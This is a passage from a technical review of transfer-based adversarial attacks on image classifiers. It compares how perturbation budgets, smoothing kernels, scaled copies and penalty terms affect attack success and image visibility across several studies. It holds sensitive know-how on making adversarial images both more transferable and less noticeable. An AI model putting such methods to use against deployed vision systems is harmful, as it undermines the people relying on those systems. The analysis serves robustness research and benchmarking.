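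The choice of targets can change the conclusion just as much. Against three modern adversarially trained networks, I-FGSM left accuracy at 96.25% and the best combination left it at 94.72%. Using an adversarially trained surrogate lowered accuracy to 86.37%. At a budget of 8, input changes that more than halved the accuracy of ordinary networks had almost no effect on the three adversarially trained targets.

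Wang and colleagues point out that newer versions of the standard ResNet weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, so two papers that both use "ResNet-50" may be testing different models. The newer weights may also change how well ResNet-50 works as a surrogate, since Zhang and colleagues had found that heavy augmentation can make a surrogate much worse. Wang and colleagues also recommend saving adversarial images as ordinary picture files before testing them. Many papers instead test unrounded pixel values, which an attacker couldn't store in a normal image file.

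## 2017 to 2026: perturbation size, visibility and success

Nearly all the success rates so far come from attacks with a perturbation budget of 16. Two attacks with the same budget can differ in how much they change the picture overall, so one may transfer better partly because it disturbs the picture more. Changes of the same overall size can also differ in how visible they are.

### How 16 became the usual budget

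Kurakin and colleagues used a perturbation budget (ε) of 16 in 2016, as did the momentum attack of 2017. Xie and colleagues chose at random from four budgets, the largest of which was 16, when they attacked the defences of the 2017 competition. Dong and colleagues set ε to 16 for the main TI experiments in 2019 without giving a reason, and Lin and colleagues also used 16 later that year. Zou, Duan and colleagues took their budget from both papers in *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (2020). By 2026, 16 was the default in the largest benchmark.

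Researchers thus kept the budget of 16 mainly because earlier papers had used it. This makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't show that 16 is the right size for a realistic attack. A budget of 16 lets a mid-grey value of 128 become anything from 112 to 144, so two identical neighbouring pixels can end up 32 levels apart. That difference is easy to miss in grass or gravel but much easier to see in a clear sky.

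### From the budget to the size of the change

The usual measure of overall change is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It is given in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r)

Here r is the root-mean-square change, the square root of the average squared change over all pixel values. If every value changes by the full budget ε, r equals ε and the PSNR is as low as the budget allows.

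| Budget ε | Lowest possible PSNR |
|---|---|
| 2 | 42.1 dB |
| 4 | 36.1 dB |
| 8 | 30.1 dB |
| 16 | 24.0 dB |
| 32 | 18.0 dB |

Halving the budget raises the minimum PSNR by 6 dB. A one-step attack comes close to this minimum, while an iterated attack usually changes the image less because some pixel values reverse direction between steps. With a budget of 16, if half the pixel values ended 16 levels away and the other half ended where they started, the root-mean-square change r would be 11.3 and the PSNR would be 27.1 dB.

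Zou and colleagues measured a PSNR of 26.81 dB for TI-DIM images made on Inception v3, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 11.6. Adding the Nesterov look-ahead left the PSNR almost unchanged, at 26.83 dB. They left SI out of these tests because of the computing time it adds. With four surrogates, making 1,000 images took 830 seconds without the scaled copies and 3,490 seconds with them.

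They argued that the sign function makes perturbations larger than necessary, since it turns even a tiny gradient entry into a full step. Their attack, AI-FGTM, instead uses the hyperbolic tangent, which also levels off at +1 and −1 for large inputs but leaves small inputs nearly unchanged. The attack also replaces momentum with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each pixel value according to its past gradients. The table shows the effect of these changes on TI-DIM, with success rates averaged over six defences.

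| Version of TI-DIM | Success rate | Average change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a kernel of length 15 | 82.0% | 10.46 |
| Hyperbolic tangent instead of the sign function | 82.4% | 9.14 |
| Adam instead of momentum | 83.6% | 9.20 |
| Both changes | 83.1% | 7.86 |
| Both changes, with a shorter kernel | 86.5% | 7.82 |
| Both changes, with a shorter kernel and growing steps | 88.0% | 8.11 |

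Together, the two changes shrink the perturbation by a quarter and raise the success rate slightly. Much of the perturbation that standard TI-DIM adds to an image therefore contributes little to transfer. The shorter kernel improves success but barely changes the size of the perturbation.

AI-FGTM scored slightly below MI-FGSM in the 2026 benchmark, but it probably changed the pictures less under the same perturbation budget. The ranking therefore doesn't show which attack would do better if both changed the pictures equally.

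### Equal size, unequal visibility

PSNR does not depend on how the changes are arranged. A perturbation that alternates between +16 and −16 from pixel to pixel has a PSNR of 24.0 dB, and so does one that alternates in blocks 12 pixels wide. At a normal viewing distance, the eye tends to blend the fine pattern into an even tone, while the blocks are more likely to appear as blotches, especially on a plain surface.

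TI's kernel shifts a perturbation from the first kind towards the second. TI-FGSM and FGSM perturbations look quite different, but the two attacks have nearly the same PSNR because the sign step still moves almost every value by ε.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) partly reflects the pattern of a perturbation. It compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the original and perturbed images, and equals 1 if the images are identical. A fine pattern disrupts the detail in each window, whereas a broad one mostly makes the whole window lighter or darker, so SSIM tends to be higher for smooth perturbations. Zou and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.78 for TI-DIM and 0.77 with the look-ahead added. They didn't measure DIM without the kernel, so these figures don't show how much the kernel affects visibility.

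### The kernel under an L2 limit

Dong and colleagues also tested TI with a limit on the overall size of the perturbation instead of the largest single change:

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ 10 · √d

The L2 norm on the left is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and d is the number of pixel values. Dividing both sides by √d gives a root-mean-square change of at most 10, or a PSNR of at least 28.1 dB.

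Under an L2 limit, the usual one-step attack scales the whole gradient to the permitted length instead of taking its sign, so values with larger gradients change more. The next table shows the sign step and the scaled step for the six-pixel gradient from the earlier TI example, (2, −1, 3, −4, −1, −3), with and without its three-pixel kernel.

| Position | L-infinity 16, no kernel | L-infinity 16, kernel | L2, no kernel | L2, kernel |
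|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +16 | +16 | +7.7 | +5.4 |
| 2 | −16 | +16 | −3.9 | +5.4 |
| 3 | +16 | +16 | +11.6 | +1.8 |
| 4 | −16 | −16 | −15.5 | −10.8 |
| 5 | −16 | −16 | −3.9 | −16.2 |
| 6 | −16 | −16 | −11.6 | −12.6 |

Under the L-infinity limit, the kernel can change only the direction in which a value moves, but under the L2 limit it also changes how far each value moves. It makes the change at position 5 four times as large, because both neighbours point the same way, and reduces the change at position 3, where the neighbours do not. The L2 limit also allows a single value to move by more than 16.

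The following averages cover the same eight defences under both limits, for images made on four surrogates together.

| Attack | L-infinity 16: no kernel | L-infinity 16: kernel | Gain in points | L2: no kernel | L2: kernel | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.4% | 36.0% | 15 | 20.9% | 21.8% | 1 |
| MI-FGSM | 45.6% | 72.8% | 27 | 36.5% | 54.0% | 17 |
| DIM | 61.9% | 82.0% | 20 | 49.9% | 62.4% | 12 |

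The kernel still helps the iterated attacks under the L2 limit, but less than under the L-infinity limit. For the one-step attack, the gain almost disappears, and the kernel lowers success against four of the eight defences. With one surrogate at a time, the kernel improves 93 of the 96 combinations of surrogate, attack and defence, but the gains are again smaller. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, for example, it adds 10 points to DIM's average success rate, compared with 21 under the L-infinity limit.

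These results don't show how much the choice of norm matters, because the perturbations also shrank, by different amounts for different attacks. For the one-step attack, the root-mean-square change fell from nearly 16 to at most 10, or by more than a third. For TI-DIM, it fell from about 11.6, based on the PSNR that Zou and colleagues measured, to at most 10, or by about 14%. The smaller gains could come from the new norm, the smaller perturbations or both.

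Lowering the L-infinity budget until the root-mean-square change is also 10 would separate the two causes. FGSM would need a budget of about 10, and TI-DIM would need about 14 if its root-mean-square change scales with the budget. Any remaining difference from the L2 results would come from the norm.

Without the kernel, plain FGSM does about as well under the L2 limit as under the L-infinity limit, despite the much smaller perturbation. Against the learned denoiser, it does far better under L2, at 18.1% compared with 4.9%. This fits the idea that smoothing helps the sign step by correcting the noisy signs of small gradient entries. The L2 step hardly changes the pixels with small gradients, so the kernel has less to correct. Dong and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

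The gain also varies by defence. Adding the kernel to DIM raised success against the denoiser by 25 points under the L-infinity limit but only 4 under the L2 limit. Against total variance minimisation, the gain was 21 points under the L2 limit and 16 under the L-infinity limit.

### Twenty-three attacks and five measures of visibility

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, compared the transfer and visibility of 23 attacks, with plain PGD as the baseline. They used 5,000 ImageNet pictures that four convolutional networks all classified correctly. The main tests used a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16.

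They ran each attack with only its core technique, so TI and SI had no momentum. Their version of TI randomly shifts the image by up to two pixels instead of using the kernel. Their version of SI multiplies the pixel values by random factors between 0.1 and 1. DIM, TI and SI each ran for 50 steps with five altered copies per step, while MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM ran for ten steps.

Besides PSNR and SSIM, the study used three other measures:

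- ΔE is the average difference in colour, on a scale designed to match human colour vision.
- LPIPS compares the features that a trained network, here AlexNet, extracts from the two pictures. A lower score means that the pictures are more alike.
- FID compares the features of the whole set of altered pictures with those of the originals, using Inception v3. A lower score again means a smaller difference.

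The success rates below are averages over the four undefended target networks, three of them convolutional and one a vision transformer.

| Attack | Success rate | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.3% | 28.1 dB | 0.714 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 62.8% | 24.9 dB | 0.576 | 0.290 | 47.6 |
| NI-FGSM | 65.4% | 26.0 dB | 0.619 | 0.300 | 47.6 |
| SI | 67.7% | 27.7 dB | 0.704 | 0.187 | 51.1 |
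| TI, with real shifts | 72.6% | 27.9 dB | 0.712 | 0.178 | 54.7 |
| DIM without momentum | 76.2% | 28.0 dB | 0.713 | 0.176 | 66.1 |

Zhao and colleagues concluded that transfer attacks sacrifice stealth, because almost all of them were more visible than PGD. For shifts and scaled copies, the loss of stealth is very small on every measure except FID. Shifts raise PGD's success rate by 18 points and lower image quality by 0.2 dB, while scaled copies raise the success rate by 13 points and lower image quality by 0.4 dB. A larger perturbation can't explain their better transfer.

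The momentum attacks MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM change the image considerably more than PGD does. This supports the 2017 suggestion that a steady direction makes the perturbation larger. Part of their advantage over PGD may come from this extra size. The full SI-NI-FGSM attack also uses momentum, so its perturbations are probably closer in visibility to NI-FGSM's than to those of SI alone.

The gap between MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM in the table is less reliable. In a second run with a budget of 8, the two had almost the same PSNR (32.1 and 32.0 dB). Halving the budget should raise the PSNR by about 6 dB if the perturbation shrinks in proportion. It rose by 5.9 dB for NI-FGSM but by 7.3 dB for MI-FGSM, so another MI-FGSM setting, such as the step size, may have changed between the runs.

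### What FID and the viewers add

FID rises sharply for shifts (TI), scaled copies (SI) and DIM even though the other measures hardly change, probably because FID uses Inception v3, which is also one of the target networks. An image that misleads a classifier also changes its internal features, so a successful attack tends to raise FID whether or not people can see the change. Success rates against Inception v3 were 43.6% for PGD, 61.8% for SI, 63.0% for TI and 69.8% for DIM, and their FID scores follow the same order. FID is therefore a poor independent measure of visibility here, and LPIPS may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

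The measures also rate smooth perturbations differently. One attack in the study uses an adversarially trained surrogate, which produces a smooth perturbation without a kernel. The attack's PSNR of 24.5 dB is among the worst in the study, but its SSIM of 0.751 is the best. Its LPIPS of 0.226 is worse than PGD's. TI's kernel might produce a similar split, but the study doesn't include it.

Zhao and colleagues also asked ten graduate students to compare 3,000 pairs of adversarial images, made from ten photographs, and choose the higher-quality image in each pair. The students rated images from attacks that use a trained image generator the lowest. Images from attacks of the same type, such as the group that includes TI, SI and DIM, generally looked more alike than images from different types. The students knew about adversarial examples and compared altered images with each other, so the results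 are weak evidence of whether an unsuspecting viewer would notice anything wrong with a single image.

A classifier can detect differences that the visibility measures miss. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of the 24 attacks produced an image. It was right 60% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. It was less accurate on input-transformation attacks such as TI and SI, whose perturbations mix fine and broad patterns.

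### Transfer under equal settings

The same study compared how well the attacks transferred when each used the same number of altered copies. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, variance tuning with 20 copies beat DIM with one, 68.6% to 65.4%, but DIM reached 76.5% when it also had 20. Zhao and colleagues concluded that DIM and shifts always beat scaled copies, added noise and mixed images. Their main results support this for DIM, but added noise averaged 72.7% on the four undefended targets, almost the same as shifts.

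They attributed the ranking to input diversity, measured as the average change each transformation causes in the network's score for its top label. DIM had the largest value, at 0.23, followed by shifts at 0.0017, scaled copies at 0.00039 and noise at 0.000091. This fits DIM's lead but not the rest of the order, since noise transfers better than scaled copies despite its lower diversity. The measure may also be too crude. If it averages rises and falls together, a transformation that changes the score a lot in both directions could appear to have little diversity because the changes cancel out.

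Zhao and colleagues found that NI-FGSM's look-ahead gave it an advantage over MI-FGSM only in the early iterations. After about ten iterations, running either attack for longer could reduce its transfer. This supports the idea that NI-FGSM does better in some benchmarks than in others because the number of iterations differs. Looking ahead along only the previous gradient worked better than using the running total of all past gradients.

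The study also reports each defended model's accuracy on clean images, which gives a baseline for the attack success rates. One adversarially trained network mislabelled 22.2% of clean images. The attack using shifts had a success rate of 22.9% against it, the one using scaled copies 22.6% and PGD 22.1%, so none added much to the network's existing errors. The network had been trained against a perturbation budget of 8, half the budget the attacks used.

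In this study, real shifts raised PGD's success rate against diffusion purification only from 13.1% to 16.1%, while the kernel raised MI-FGSM's by 19 points in the 2026 benchmark. Zhao and colleagues explain that this defence has trouble removing broad patterns because it relies on fine random noise. The purifying network NRP, whose training images contained broader patterns, has the opposite weakness. The two tests used different base attacks and settings, but the results fit the view that the kernel works by smoothing rather than by imitating shifts.

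### Half the budget can reverse a ranking

Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests on undefended models with a perturbation budget of 8. The next table adds CDA, an attack that trains a generator once and then clips its output to whatever budget the attacker chooses.

| Attack | Average success, ε = 16 | Average success, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| CDA | 94.6% | 41.3% |
| DIM without momentum | 76.2% | 62.8% |
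| TI, with real shifts | 72.6% | 57.8% |
| SI | 67.7% | 48.8% |
| NI-FGSM | 65.4% | 47.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 62.8% | 46.0% |
| PGD | 54.3% | 36.3% |

CDA is the best attack in the table by 18 points at a budget of 16, but it beats only PGD at 8. Someone who saw only the first column would choose the wrong attack for a small budget. A score at one budget doesn't show how quickly an attack weakens as the budget shrinks or where another attack overtakes it.

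The other six attacks rank in the same order at both budgets, but the gaps change. Shifts lead PGD by 18 points at a budget of 16 and by 22 at a budget of 8. The lead of scaled copies over PGD hardly changes (13 and 12 points), and NI-FGSM's lead over MI-FGSM shrinks from 2.6 points to 1.2. On these targets, shifts help more at the smaller budget and the look-ahead helps less. Two budgets are too few to show whether this continues at 4 or 2.

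### Comparing attacks at the same success rate

The two budgets also allow a fairer comparison of visibility. Shifts at a budget of 8 succeed more often on average than PGD at 16 (57.8% against 54.3%), and their images score better on all five measures. Their PSNR, for example, is 33.3 dB, compared with 28.1 dB for PGD. Shifts at 8 have a higher success rate than PGD at 16 on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, but their rate is about two points lower on Inception v3 and the vision transformer.

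The other attacks would match PGD's 54.3% at a budget between 8 and 16. The table gives estimates based on a straight line between the two measured points.

| Attack | Budget needed for 54.3% success | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| MI-FGSM | about 12 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| NI-FGSM | about 11 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| SI | about 10 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| TI, with real shifts | below 8 | above 0.86 | below 0.07 |

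Momentum and the look-ahead let the attacker use a smaller budget, but the perturbations fill more of it, so they are about as visible as PGD's. Scaled copies and shifts give a clear advantage. Linear interpolation between the two points probably makes MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and SI look slightly worse than they are. Success rises more slowly as the budget grows, so the attacks would need slightly less budget than estimated. LPIPS rises faster as the budget grows, so its true value is likely lower than the interpolated one.

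### Curves from 2 to 32

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison with many more budgets in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*. They varied ε from 2 to 32 and plotted each attack's success rate as a curve against eight measures of visibility. Two curves can be compared at the same success rate to see which attack is less visible, or at the same visibility to see which succeeds more often. An attack whose curve is better throughout is the better choice at any budget, at least by that measure of visibility.

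Dai and colleagues found that stronger attacks were generally less visible than weaker ones at the same success rate. At ε = 16, PGD looked cleaner than most transfer attacks but succeeded only 32% of the time. Stronger attacks reached 32% with much smaller perturbation budgets, and at those budgets their images scored better than PGD's on the reported measures. They therefore argue that transfer and stealth appear to conflict only because attacks are compared at a fixed budget.

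In their results at a fixed budget of ε = 16, stronger attacks do not score as more visible on every measure. NIQE scores an image's naturalness without comparing it to the original, and lower scores are better.

| Attack | Success rate | PSNR | LPIPS | NIQE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 28.6 dB | 0.155 | 8.3 | 40.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 26.9 dB | 0.289 | 13.1 | 59.9 |
| DIM with momentum | 57.1% | 26.9 dB | 0.296 | 10.3 | 76.4 |
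| OPS | 96.1% | 26.2 dB | 0.293 | 6.8 | 143.2 |

OPS succeeds more than twice as often as MI-FGSM, but the two have nearly the same LPIPS scores, and OPS has the better NIQE score. FID gets steadily worse as success rises, possibly because it partly measures how well the images mislead Inception v3.

These success rates cover seven undefended targets and the surrogate itself, which the attacks mislead almost every time. If PGD misled the surrogate on every image, it misled the seven targets only about 22% of the time. Including the surrogate raises every curve and narrows the differences between attacks.

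Dai and colleagues also showed that an attack doesn't need to use its whole budget. Their method, ST, adds a penalty to the attack's objective:

maximise J(x + δ, y) − λ · ‖δ‖∞  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. ST keeps a running correction that grows where the perturbation is large, and subtracts it from the attack's usual direction at each step. Applied to MI-FGSM at ε = 16, it raised the PSNR from 26.9 to 29.5 dB, lowered LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198, and raised the success rate from 42.9% to 44.2%. The root-mean-square change fell by about a quarter. The largest change usually stayed at 16, so the improvement probably comes from fewer values reaching that limit.

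At the same success rate, MI-FGSM with ST was better than plain MI-FGSM on the plotted measures across the whole range of perturbation budgets. Using a smaller budget for plain MI-FGSM would therefore not have achieved the same result.

The seven attacks in the main tests don't include TI, SI or NI. ST changes only the last part of each step, so it should also work with TI's smoothed gradient, SI's scaled copies or NI's look-ahead. It's uncertain whether ST would help these attacks as much as the seven tested, especially TI, whose advantage may depend on the sign step restoring the amplitude that the smoothing kernel removes.

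Zhao and colleagues' results at two budgets give some evidence about shifts, scaled copies and the look-ahead, but none about how the kernel performs at small budgets. A direct test would compare MI-FGSM with and without the kernel over the same range of budgets. It would need separate curves for defended and undefended targets, since the kernel affects them differently. It would also need human viewers, since the broad patches that the kernel produces may get better SSIM scores even if people notice them more easily.
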